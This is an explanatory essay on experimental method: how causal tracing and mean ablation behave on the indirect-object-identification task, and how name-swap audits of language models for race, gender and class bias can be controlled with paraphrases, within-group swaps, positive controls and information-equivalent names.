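Causal tracing, an influential 2022 method, removes information from a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens instead of swapping a name. Adding noise is easier because it doesn't require a second name of the same length. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on several tasks and recommended replacing tokens whenever possible.

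They argue that heavy noise produces activations unlike any from ordinary text, so the model's parts may stop working as usual. In the IOI task, the name movers normally gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When the researchers changed the second "John" to "Mary", the result was still an ordinary IOI sentence, and the name movers behaved as usual with the roles of the two names reversed. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the name movers split their attention, giving 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John".

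Restoring the values from the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a name replacement (a patching effect of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise also made one duplicate-token head appear to harm performance on two of the three measures, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

The direction of the error is unpredictable. In tests of factual recall with GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family, noise made the most important layers stand out two to five times as much as replacement did. When GPT-J, another model, added and subtracted, replacement gave the sharper result. Zhang and Nanda therefore don't claim that noise always exaggerates, and they call their evidence for the explanation tentative. They still see a use for noise when no suitable replacement exists or the replacement has a different number of tokens.

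Researchers prefer replacement, which requires the new name to have as many tokens as the old one. The easiest way to ensure this is to use only single-token names.

### What the name pool hides

Mean ablation removes whatever varies between ABC prompts and keeps whatever stays the same, such as the fact that a head is outputting a name. It also keeps every other property that the whole pool shares. A head's output for one name has two parts:

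output for this name = average output over the pool + this name's difference from the average

Mean ablation removes the variation in a head's output across the pool and leaves the average. Suppose a head writes a signal of strength 5 for every common English first name and 0 for any other word. In a pool of only such names, its average is 5, so mean ablation replaces 5 with 5 and the output doesn't change. The head appears irrelevant even if the model cannot do the task without it. If half the pool were names that gave a signal of 0, the average would be 2.5. Ablating the head would then change its output for every name, and the researcher might notice an effect.

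The original experiment used only English first names that GPT-2's tokenizer encodes as a single token. The method therefore cannot detect whether some heads help identify a word as a familiar English name or depend on the name being a single token. The circuit describes how the model selects between two such names once it has processed them as names.

The logit difference has a similar limitation, which researchers chose deliberately. Zhang and Nanda consider a head that raises the logits of all single-token names equally, which would leave the difference between "Mary" and "John" unchanged. They count this as an advantage because such a head does not help to choose between the two names. That is reasonable for studying how the model makes its choice, but the head could be part of the reason the model handles some names better than others.

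The effects of properties that vary within the pool, such as the gender a name suggests, can also disappear because they cancel out in the average. Suppose a head always adds 1 to the logit of "Mary". This raises the logit difference by 1 when "Mary" is the right answer and lowers it by 1 when it is the wrong one. Random sampling puts each name in both roles equally often, so the average effect is zero. A researcher would have to compare results name by name to find the preference, just as an auditor needs the flip rate as well as the average gap.

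### From one experiment to a standard test

The practice spread as other researchers adopted the task. *MIB*, a 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods, includes 40,000 IOI sentences built from 43 templates and 166 names, which it describes as common English first names. Some names came from the original experiment, and ChatGPT suggested others, which the researchers checked by hand. They also checked that every name is a single token in each of the four models they tested: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. A name is excluded if any of the four tokenizers splits it, which narrows the pool further.

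The benchmark pairs each sentence with eight edited versions. Six follow the exchanges and random replacements that Wang and colleagues used, and a seventh combines them. It uses the eighth, which it labels "ABC", to find circuits. This label can mislead because the benchmark replaces only the second occurrence of the repeated name, whereas the 2022 experiment replaced all three names. The benchmark's version corresponds to the sentence with "Mary", "John" and "Bob" in the table above.

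The difference affects what a circuit has to contain. The benchmark tests a circuit by replacing the activations outside it with those from the paired prompt. In the version with "Bob", the text before "Bob" is identical to the original, so the activations there are too. The previous-token heads act at "went", before the edit. Replacing their output there changes nothing, so a circuit can leave out this step without affecting the test result. With three new names, the activations at "went" would differ, and the omission could affect the result. *MIB* acknowledges the general point that the paired prompt largely defines the task.

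The benchmark has a private test set, with names and objects that do not appear in the public data, to check that a circuit works for more than particular names and objects. But the private names also come from the pool of common English first names that all four tokenizers encode as single tokens, so a good score is not evidence that a circuit works for rare names or names of several tokens.

One of the benchmark's measures, the circuit-model distance, compares a method's circuits with the full model at a range of circuit sizes. Zero is a perfect match, and randomly chosen circuits score about 0.7 on this task. The best methods in *MIB* scored between 0.01 and 0.03, depending on the model. On GPT-2 small, one fast approximation to activation patching scored 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.03 with activations from the paired prompts. The second version had an advantage because the benchmark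 also uses the paired prompts for scoring.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition based on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, all using the benchmark's sentences and names. The strongest entries combined several methods or dropped connections whose effect changed direction from sample to sample. On the IOI task with GPT-2 small, the best distance was 0.02, leaving almost no room for improvement. One of the methods that reached it scored 0.57 on Qwen-2.5, not much better than a random circuit, although the names and templates came from the same lists.

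## Is the effect larger than that of any small edit?

When auditors count changed answers, the effect of a name swap is often no larger than that of any small edit. Language models also change their answers after harmless rewording, and some do so when given the same prompt twice, so a changed answer after a name swap may not be a response to race or gender. An average gap between groups is harder to explain this way, but it depends on which names the auditor picked.

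### Gender edits and paraphrases

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They kept 919 questions that asked for a diagnosis and in which the patient's gender should not matter. They swapped all the gender terms, such as "he" and "she", in one version of each question, and in another had a language model reword one sentence without changing the gender. An 8-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family changed 14.9 per cent of its answers after the gender edit and 14.1 per cent after the paraphrase. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 27 per cent of the time.

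An auditor who ran only the gender edit might have reported that one diagnosis in seven depends on the patient's gender. In a larger, 70-billion-parameter model, gender edits changed 7.4 per cent of diagnoses and paraphrases changed 6.0 per cent. The difference is statistically significant, so gender seems to have had some effect on the larger model, but paraphrases produced about four fifths as many changes as gender edits did.

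A benign edit, such as this paraphrase, changes the wording in a way that should not affect the answer. Like the placebo in a drug trial, it measures how much of the response would have occurred anyway.

Yang and colleagues then reanalysed *MedPerturb*, a 2025 study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. It uses 100 patient descriptions, with three yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the patient can manage at home. They tested four edits: swapping the gender terms, removing them, adding uncertain phrases such as "maybe", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. They ran 120 tests, covering each combination of question, edit, two Llama models and five measures of change. The edit had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase in only 5 tests, all of which involved colourful language, not gender, in the smaller model. With 100 patients,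 the tests could have missed small effects.

Rerunning the same prompt would have been a weaker control than paraphrasing it. The researchers drew ten answers to every prompt, and in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers by more than they ordinarily varied between runs. In 12 of those 14, the effect did not stand out from that of a paraphrase. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may account for part of the drop, but the result suggests that an auditor who only measures variation between reruns will count too many effects as real.

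### Why a single edit is several changes

Yang and colleagues describe the problem as a compound treatment, a term from causal inference for a treatment that combines the factor under study with other changes. To measure the effect of a patient's gender, a researcher might replace "male" with "female". This changes the stated gender, but it also changes which tokens the model reads, how common they are and how well they fit the surrounding text. Changing the pronouns instead might give a different result. "The effect of gender" has a single value only if every way of writing the change has the same effect, an assumption known as treatment variation irrelevance.

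A paraphrase estimates how much an edit of its size changes the answers by itself, though it cannot separate the parts of the bundle. Its size therefore has to match that of the edit being tested. When the researchers raised the share of tokens changed by a paraphrase from 5 to 60 per cent, the flip rate on the question about managing at home rose from 6 to 14 per cent. A one-word gender edit would therefore look harmless if compared with a heavy paraphrase, and a long edit would look important if compared with a light one.

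The researchers measured the share of tokens each edit changed, then asked GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changed the same share, allowing it up to 50 attempts. One patient's 58-token message described arm pain after sneezing. The gender edit changed one token, and so did the matched paraphrase, which turned "a somewhat intense ache" into "a fairly intense ache".

The example also shows that a paraphrase can alter the meaning. "Fairly intense" may suggest slightly more pain than "somewhat intense", and a doctor could reasonably take that into account. If paraphrases do alter the meaning, the baseline is too high and real effects will fail to exceed it. Yang and colleagues accept this objection, and they interpret a null result as a failure to distinguish the edit from rewording, not as evidence that gender has no effect.

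### Changes too small to flip an answer

Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. The most likely answer is still "yes", so the flip rate records nothing. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities directly, for example with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after the edit, and M is their average, then:

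JSD = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

KL(P, M) = sum over the possible answers of P × log₂(P / M)

The JSD is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. In the example it is about 0.02, which is small, but every pair of prompts yields a JSD, whereas a flip rate counts only the pairs that cross the decision boundary.

The researchers checked the advantage in simulations by adding effects of known size to real model outputs. In one typical case, the JSD detected moderate effects almost every time, while the flip rate detected them little more often than the 5 per cent expected from false alarms. The difference matters most when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer. For example, the smaller Llama model said that 99 of the 100 patients needed resources such as tests or a referral, so very few answers were close enough to the boundary to flip.

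The JSD measures the size of a change but not its direction, so Yang and colleagues also used regression on *Bias in Bios*, a collection of professional biographies. They asked two Qwen3 models whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a man's biography into a woman's lowered the logit of "professor" relative to "nurse" by about 0.5, which cuts the odds of "professor" by about 40 per cent. In the larger model, swapping gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, because the model's logits usually favoured one profession by far more than 0.5. The gender bias was therefore clear even when compared with the effect of paraphrasing, although it would have looked negligible from the flip rate alone.

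These measures require the model's token probabilities, which are not available for some commercial models, including Claude. An auditor can instead estimate the probabilities by asking such a model the same question many times, but this costs more.

### What carries over to names

In most of these experiments the researchers edited gender terms, so 14.9 and 14.1 per cent are not estimates of the effect of a name swap. The same reasoning applies to name swaps, which need the control even more because names have many confounds.

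One of their experiments changed names, along with words for race and gender, in Q-Pain, a set of patient descriptions for testing bias in pain treatment. GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, treated two demographic groups significantly differently in 5 of 28 comparisons. In 4 of those, a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. Two Qwen3 models showed no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian patients.

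The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence against bias than it may seem. A paraphrase could shift every group's answers in the same way and leave a real difference between them. To attribute the group difference to wording, the researchers would have to show that it is no larger than the paraphrase's effect, and finding that both are significant does not show this.

The same issue affects their reanalysis of *DiscrimEval*, a benchmark that asks for yes-or-no decisions about people. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by an average of 1.00 in Llama-3.1-70B. None of the 14 changes of race, gender or age that the researchers tested had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase, but these tests ignored direction. A paraphrase can move individual answers just as far, some up and some down, without changing the average.

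A flip rate should therefore be compared with a benign-edit baseline, but an average gap also has a direction that needs explaining. In the audit of fourteen hiring models, general sensitivity to wording could explain why GPT-3.5-turbo changed some of its answers, but not why the flips favoured White-associated names by two to one. That imbalance must come from something that differs systematically between the two lists of names.

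### Swaps within a group

A within-group swap is a closer control for a name swap than a paraphrase is. The auditor replaces a name with another associated with the same race and gender, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. This changes the same kind of word in the same place but keeps the suggested group the same. If answers flip as often as they do when the group changes, the flip rate is not evidence that the model is responding to the group.

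*EQUITRIAGE*, the audit of emergency triage, included this control for two models. The table gives the share of 9,346 pairs in which the model assigned a different level of urgency.

| Difference between the two prompts | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 12.0% | 11.7% |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 19.2% |
| Name only, within the same race and gender | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| None intended: name, gender and age removed from both | 11.9% | 0.5% |

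With DeepSeek, changing only the name within a group flipped 9.9 per cent of the answers, not far below the 12.0 per cent for the full swap. For the last row, the researchers removed the name, gender and age, so the two prompts in a pair should have been the same or nearly so. DeepSeek still answered them differently in 11.9 per cent of pairs. Its flip rate may therefore be almost entirely noise between runs.

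When name and gender changed, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as it did the man. With name, gender and age removed, the ratio was 1.00. The model seems to treat women as less urgent, but the evidence for this is the direction of the flips rather than their number.

Gemini's results are harder to interpret. The within-group swap flipped more answers than the full swap, which would be surprising if the two were comparable, but the researchers ran Gemini's gender-only and name-only conditions through a different provider from the main experiment. They collected one new answer per pair in each condition and appear to have compared it with an original answer from the first provider, so a difference between the providers could have added flips to both conditions. When they sent 499 identical prompts twice through the second provider, only 0.4 per cent of the answers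 changed, but this test could not detect a difference between providers.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) includes a similar control in its audit of five models in hiring, lending and medical triage. In one condition, the model ranked four applications of varying quality under names from a single race and gender. The researchers then divided these names into made-up groups and analysed them as if the groups were real. Any difference between these groups is a false alarm, so this condition measures the design's false alarm rate.

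### Names compared with credentials and framing

Researchers can also compare a name effect with the effects of edits unrelated to identity. Basu and Chakraborty tested eleven models on decisions in ten fields and compared three types of edit. Demographic edits, which changed names or other signs of identity, flipped 2.2 per cent of decisions on average. Authority edits changed the source of a claim, for example from a top analyst at JP Morgan to a retail investor's blog, and flipped 5.8 per cent. Framing edits, such as replacing "95% of patients survived" with "5% of patients died", flipped 5.0 per cent.

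The noise estimate comes from 300 pairs of texts that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, such as "significant" and "substantial". About 5 per cent of these pairs flipped. Demographic edits flipped decisions less often than this in all ten fields, and authority and framing edits did so at close to this rate overall. The clear exception was finance, where authority edits flipped 22.6 per cent of investment decisions and framing edits 20.4 per cent.

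Oddly, changing a name mattered less than changing a comma, perhaps because the control texts contained more borderline decisions. The figures for single fields are rough, since each combination of field and edit had only about 110 pairs across all eleven models. An authority edit can also be relevant to the decision, because an investor has some reason to trust a professional analyst more than a blog. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that a name swap was not an unusually disruptive edit in these tests.

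The flip rate may also depend on the texts being edited. When Basu and Chakraborty built 200 pairs from real criminal records, demographic edits flipped 7.5 per cent of GPT-5.2's decisions, compared with 2.0 per cent on the invented cases. Without benign edits to the same records, it is unclear how much of the increase is due to the names.

### Names as a sample

Even a gap that exceeds every benign edit may be due to a few unusual names. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, names within the same group drew quite different callback rates from employers:

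| White women | Black women | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily 7.9% | Aisha 2.2% | Todd 5.9% | Rasheed 3.0% |
| Anne 8.3% | Keisha 3.8% | Neil 6.6% | Tremayne 4.3% |
| Jill 8.4% | Tamika 5.5% | Geoffrey 6.8% | Kareem 4.7% |
| Allison 9.5% | Lakisha 5.5% | Brett 6.8% | Darnell 4.8% |
| Laurie 9.7% | Tanisha 5.8% | Brendan 7.7% | Tyrone 5.3% |
| Sarah 9.8% | Latoya 8.4% | Greg 7.8% | Hakim 5.5% |
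| Meredith 10.2% | Kenya 8.7% | Matthew 9.0% | Jamal 6.6% |
| Carrie 13.1% | Latonya 9.1% | Jay 13.4% | Leroy 9.4% |
| Kristen 13.1% | Ebony 9.6% | Brad 15.9% | Jermaine 9.6% |

An experiment with only Emily and Ebony would have shown a gap of 1.7 points in favour of the Black-associated name, while one with only Kristen and Aisha would have shown a gap of 10.9 points in favour of the white-associated name.

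Some of this spread is chance. Each woman's name appeared on about 200 applications, so even if employers treated the names identically, their callback rates would vary with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The rates for White women's names vary by about that much, but those for Black women's names vary somewhat more, so employers may have responded to differences among the Black women's names. Each man's name appeared on only about 60 applications, and Brad's high rate comes from ten callbacks.

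An auditor of a language model can test each name thousands of times, which removes most of this kind of chance. Differences between the names themselves remain. If the names in each group vary with a standard deviation of s, and the auditor draws n names per group at random, the standard error of the gap from the choice of names alone is:

standard error = √(s²/n + s²/n) = s × √(2/n)

Suppose s is 3 percentage points. With 2 names per group, the standard error is 3 × √(2/2) = 3 points, so a gap of almost 6 points could easily result from the choice of names. With 9 names per group the error is 1.4 points, and with 40 it is about 0.7 points, small enough for the audit to detect a gap of 2 points most of the time. Adding résumés does not reduce this error, because every new résumé carries the same names. The formula applies when the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about a whole group of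 names, not when they only want to know how a model treats Emily and Ebony.

Recent audits differ widely in how many names they use per group. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, note that with one name per group, an auditor cannot tell whether an effect comes from the group or from the particular name. They used two names for each combination of race and sex in one set of cases and ten in another. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a hiring audit, used 400 first names, 40 for each combination of five racial or ethnic groups and two genders.

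Auditors can also measure how much the choice of individual names matters. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 pairs of first and last names, five for each combination of race and gender. After they accounted for the groups, differences between individual names had a standard deviation of only 0.004, on a scale where the scores have a standard deviation of 1. Leaving out any one name changed the main estimates by at most 0.02. No single name was responsible for the result, though five per group is a small sample.

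### Could the audit have detected a bias?

Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant difference between demographic groups in any of their 36 planned comparisons. A null result like this could mean that the models treat the groups equally or that the audit could not detect bias. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), a résumé audit of three models, criticises earlier studies for rarely checking which explanation is right. Auditors can check by running a positive control, a test in which they know there is an effect to find.

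*Minimal But Conditional* used a real difference in candidate quality as its positive control, and the models responded to it. The audit then weakened the candidates, loosened the instructions and added language about "culture fit" to make bias more likely, but the effects of race and gender stayed very small. The positive control rules out the possibility that the models ignored the résumés, but it doesn't show that the audit could detect a gap of one or two points, because differences in quality can be much larger than that.

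To make the expected effect as obvious as possible, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender terms and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two Llama models changed 87 and 96 per cent of their answers, far more than after a paraphrase. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older, which had almost no effect beyond that of a paraphrase. Their method can therefore detect a strong effect without flagging every edit.

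To test whether their analysis could find smaller effects, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and checked how much of each it recovered. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, one of 0.25 as 0.19, and one of 0.10 as 0.08, though the last estimate was uncertain enough that the true value could have been zero. This tests the statistics but cannot show whether the models associated the names with a race. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure that association, but Gaebler and colleagues had in their hiring audit.

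A null result is most useful when it comes with a limit on how large any missed effect could be. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models ranked Asian applicants 0.067 positions lower than White ones. Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty of that size against applicants with Black-associated names in hiring, but not in lending or triage, because the smallest effects they could reliably detect there were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively.

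Young and Matthews also report such limits. To reduce noise, they compared patients using the same case and, where the system allowed it, the same random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices). None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study was significant after correction for the number of tests. They could rule out average differences of more than one point in pain ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. Their smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about strong opioids, so it could have missed a substantial bias in prescribing.

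## What do names signal besides race and gender, and would direct labels work better?

Names also signal social class, age and citizenship. Americans tend to assume that people with typically Black or Hispanic names have less education and lower incomes. The names they most readily recognise as Black are also mostly ones that less educated mothers choose. An explicit label such as "Gender: female" is clearer, but readers can still infer other things from it. Labels also seem to affect how language models answer. In a 2026 comparison, models favoured women more when the prompt stated each candidate's gender than when it gave only a name.

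### Which parents choose distinctive names

Fryer and Levitt (2003), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, examined the birth certificates of more than 16 million children born in California between 1961 and 2000. For each first name and year, they calculated a Black Name Index:

index = 100 × P(name | Black) / [P(name | Black) + P(name | White)]

P(name | Black) is the share of that year's Black babies who received the name, and P(name | White) is the same share for White babies. The index is 0 for a name that only White parents chose, 50 for one equally popular in both groups and 100 for one that only Black parents chose. A name four times as popular among Black parents scores 80, but the share of its bearers who are Black also depends on how many babies each group has. In a place with ten White babies for every Black baby, that share would be only about 29 per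 cent.

In the 1960s, Black and White parents chose fairly similar names. Many Black parents then switched to distinctive ones in the early 1970s. In segregated areas, the typical Black girl's name went from twice as popular among Black parents as among White parents to more than twenty times as popular. Fryer and Levitt think the Black Power movement best explains the switch, though they call the evidence for this "far from overwhelming".

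At first, a distinctive name revealed little about a family's circumstances. By the 1980s and 1990s, mothers who chose such names were more likely to be young, poor, unmarried and less educated. The names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment date from the 1970s, before the link with class was strong. But employers read those résumés a generation later and may have judged the names by newer naming habits.

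Even in the 1990s, the parents' circumstances, the hospital and the neighbourhood together explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in the index. Still, a name could add to the information in a résumé. Fryer and Levitt found that, among Black women with the same age, education and postcode as adults, those with names that no White woman had were 10 percentage points more likely to have been born to a teenage mother than those with names equally common among Black and White women. An employer could therefore use a name to guess at an applicant's background, which would probably be illegal but would not require any hostility towards Black people. After controlling for a woman's circumstances at birth, the researchers found little sign that a distinctive name made her later life worse.

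### What readers infer from a name

Birth records show who has a name, but the result of an experiment depends on what readers believe about that name. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 Americans to type the race or ethnicity they associated with each name in a series. He drew on 200 first names and gave some respondents surnames too. The table shows how often respondents identified Black-associated first names as Black.

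| Black-associated first names | Identified as Black |
|---|---|
| With a typically Black surname | 82.5% |
| With no surname | 75.0% |
| With a typically White surname | 66.5% |
| Quarter of names with the least educated mothers | 91.8% |
| Middle half | 76.8% |
| Quarter of names with the most educated mothers | 59.5% |

When first names were paired with a typically Black surname, more than 95 per cent of respondents identified DaShawn, Tanisha and Jamal as Black, but fewer than 65 per cent did so for Bria, Sade and Jasmine. Respondents more often recognised Black-associated names that less educated mothers chose, while the reverse was true of White-associated names.

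If auditors pick the names that signal race most clearly, the Black-associated names will mostly come from less educated families and the White-associated names from more educated ones. If they instead pick Black-associated names from educated families, many readers will not recognize the names as Black. Either way, the names represent only some Black Americans. Of the Black children born in New York State between 1994 and 2012, only 18.9 per cent had a name that Black mothers gave more often than White mothers did.

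An experiment can miss discrimination if its names signal race only weakly. Gaddis describes three résumé experiments that compared for-profit colleges with other colleges at around the same time and in many of the same cities. One paired ordinary or White-associated first names with Black-associated surnames and found no racial discrimination. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the names may not explain that result.

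Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, measured the class signal directly. Earlier studies were small. Landgrave and Weller, for instance, tested 12 names, all men's. The new study combined five surveys with 11,530 respondents and 1,000 full names. In three of the surveys, respondents guessed each person's education and income. They placed people with White- and Asian-associated names highest, then those with Black-associated names, then those with Hispanic-associated names.

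These respondents had guessed each person's race first, which might have made them think in stereotypes. But the fourth survey asked only about social class, and the pattern was similar. Although ratings varied widely within each group, most White-associated names ranked above most Black-associated ones.

In the fifth survey, the researchers told respondents what degree each person had. Respondents still assigned people with Black-associated names to a lower social class when both groups had high school diplomas or both had state university degrees. An Ivy League degree narrowed the gap considerably but did not close it. Giving two applicants the same education, as most résumé audits do, therefore at best reduces the class signal without removing it.

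Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, published a dataset of more than 44,000 ratings of 600 full names by 4,026 respondents, covering perceived race, income, education and citizenship. An auditor can use it to find names that differ in perceived race but have similar education ratings. The ratings come from three of the five surveys in the 2022 study, so they don't independently confirm its findings. They also show that names signal citizenship. Respondents were about 20 percentage points less likely to think a person was a US citizen when the name was Hispanic-associated than when it was White-associated.

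Names also suggest age. In *What Age Is in a Name?*, Johfre (2020) asked 830 Americans to guess the age of an average person with a given first name, using a list of 228 names. The average guesses ranged from 16 for Cayden to 66 for Deloris. The list included all 36 first names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. The White-associated names from that experiment suggested an average age of 38, and the Black-associated names suggested 32. Leroy was the only one of the 228 names that clearly suggested someone both Black and over 40.

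Age probably doesn't explain the callback gap in that experiment. The résumés gave employers other clues to applicants' ages, and older-sounding names did not consistently do better. For example, Anne suggested a woman of 51 and Kristen one of 28, but Kristen drew more callbacks. In their audit of fourteen models, Gao and colleagues reduced the problem of names signaling age by giving both profiles in a pair the same age. Johfre found that people often misjudge when a name was popular, so an auditor who wants to match names on age can't rely on birth records.

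Johfre's results on class differ somewhat from those of Crabtree and colleagues. Johfre's names only weakly signalled whether a person's parents had gone to college. But Johfre had not picked names to vary in class, and asked about the parents' education rather than the person's own. Names that sounded White still tended to suggest college-educated parents, with a correlation of 0.67.

### Information equivalence

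Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, named the assumption that these extra signals threaten. Two versions of a text are information equivalent if readers of both have the same beliefs about everything except the feature that the experimenter means to change. For a name swap, this means that for every background feature F:

average belief about F, given name a = average belief about F, given name b

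Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a survey that describes a country as a democracy. The description also changes where respondents think the country is. If they then oppose attacking it, the reason could be its presumed location rather than its being a democracy.

In the New York birth records used in Gaddis's study, about 92 per cent of boys named DaQuan had Black mothers, as did the same share of boys named Jabari. But only 13 per cent of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 57 per cent of the Jabaris' mothers. If an auditor replaces Jake, a White-associated name that educated mothers favour, with DaQuan, a reader familiar with these patterns will change their guess about the applicant's family as well as the applicant's race, so the pair is not information equivalent. Replacing Jake with Jabari would change the class signal less. A reader who knows nothing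 about either name's history might draw no conclusion about class, so auditors need ratings as well as birth records.

Comparing the two swaps would not be enough to separate race from class. Suppose employers ignore class and lower the callback rate by 3 percentage points for anyone they take to be Black. By Gaddis's recognition rates, the names with the least educated mothers would produce a gap of 3 × 0.918, or about 2.8 points, and the names with the most educated mothers would produce a gap of 3 × 0.595, or about 1.8 points. An auditor might attribute the one-point difference to class, although it arises only because fewer employers recognise the second set of names as Black. To avoid this mistake, the auditor has to measure both how well each name conveys race and what class it suggests.

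The class signal may not matter much in real correspondence experiments. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring social class from the names. Butler and Homola tested this assumption in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, combining an experiment that used many aliases with detailed public records. If recipients had responded to class, aliases from the same racial group but with different class associations should have drawn different responses. Crabtree and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the status a name signals did not influence the recipients.

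This can be reconciled with the surveys, because a survey makes people think about the class of a stranger called Tanisha, while a busy official answering an email may never think about it. Crabtree and colleagues make the same point about their results, but they suspect that hiring managers and landlords have more reason than public officials to consider an applicant's class. The evidence from officials may therefore not extend to hiring.

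### Is class a confound or part of race?

Suppose an employer rejects an applicant named Lakisha because he assumes that Black applicants come from poor families. One researcher might call this class bias and try to remove it from the estimate, while another might call it a clear case of racial discrimination. Crabtree and colleagues describe this as a disagreement over whether the class signal is a "bug" or a "feature", and they think the answer depends on the study's purpose.

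Suppose Black-associated names lower the callback rate by 3 percentage points, and 1 of those points comes from assumptions about class. An auditor who uses typical names will measure 3 points, while one who matches the names on perceived class will measure 2. Both figures are right, but only the first includes the employer's whole reaction to a typically Black name. If the employer assumes the applicant is poor because the applicant is Black, controlling for class removes part of the effect the researcher wanted to measure. Statisticians call this post-treatment bias. Matching also limits the audit to names with unusual class associations for their group.

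In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), Sen and Wasow treat race as a collection of elements, such as skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and social status, instead of one fixed property. This lets researchers study race in experiments, by changing some of the elements or by showing a decision-maker a different cue, such as a name. On this view, a researcher should state which elements an experiment changes, and should not call the result "the effect of race" without qualification.

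In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann raised a deeper objection to counterfactual tests, which assume that an applicant's race can change while everything else stays the same. If race consists of social meanings and relationships, it cannot be separated from where people live, which schools they attend and what others assume about them, so holding these constant removes much of what makes race matter.

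The objection applies to ordinary résumé audits. An auditor who changes the name but keeps the address and the school is treating the name as part of race and the other two as separate qualifications. No statistical test can justify that decision, because it depends on a prior view of what race is and which kinds of treatment are unfair.

A defender of audits can reply that the experiment measures how an employer or a model treats applicants with a given name, so it only needs to change the name, not anyone's race. If applicants called Lakisha get fewer interviews than equally qualified applicants called Emily, that is true whatever theory of race one holds, and it matters to the applicants who get fewer interviews.

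The reply succeeds for this narrow claim. But an auditor who also claims that the employer discriminated by race has to explain why reacting to these names counts as racial discrimination, and Kohler-Hausmann's objection still applies to that broader claim. Crabtree and colleagues accept that researchers often cannot separate the traits a name signals. They think most experiments with names probably capture both racial and class bias.

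### What language models associate with names

Ratings from American survey respondents may not describe what a language model associates with a name. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), Gautam and colleagues criticise language researchers for treating names as stand-ins for their bearers' race or gender. This practice can misclassify people and lead to wrong conclusions. Auditors can avoid part of this problem by claiming only to measure responses to names associated with a group. They still have to check whether the model makes the intended association, as Gaebler and colleagues did by asking their models for each candidate's race and gender.

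Even a strong association may have no effect on decisions. In the audit with Chilean surnames, Abdullah X measured associations and decisions in eight models. Ten of the surnames belong to families that earlier research linked to Santiago's elite, ten are common, and ten are rare names that control for unfamiliarity.

To measure the association, Abdullah X gave the models a surname and told them to divide 100 probability points among ranked outcomes, such as universities of different prestige. A second version let them answer that a surname did not give enough information. For the decisions, the models scored 192 invented profiles for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile appeared with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name. The table compares elite with common surnames, except in the third column, which covers only elite surnames.

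| Model | Extra points for high status | Inferred status when free to decline | Effect on decisions (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 100% | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 100% | +0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | 75% | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | 0% | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0% | +0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | 0% | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 5% | +0.095 |
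| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | 0% | −0.034 |

Gemini and Claude strongly associated the elite surnames with high status, but the surnames had almost no effect on their decisions. Abdullah X ruled out an effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction for five of the eight models. The estimates for the two GPT models were too imprecise to rule one out. Llama had the largest effect, close to a tenth of a standard deviation, although its association between the surnames and status was among the weakest.

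Across the eight models, the correlation between association and effect was 0.20. With so few models, this figure is compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative correlation to a strong positive one. The results for individual models are more informative because they show that a model can have a strong association that does not affect its output. An auditor therefore cannot show that class explains a racial gap just by showing that the model links certain names to poverty.

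The decision tasks may have made it easy for the models to ignore surnames, since each profile listed four relevant qualifications and most prompts specified how much weight to give them. Removing those weights did not produce a clear advantage for elite surnames either. Abdullah X had planned to repeat some runs and test an English-language setting, but cancelled both because spending had passed a preset limit.

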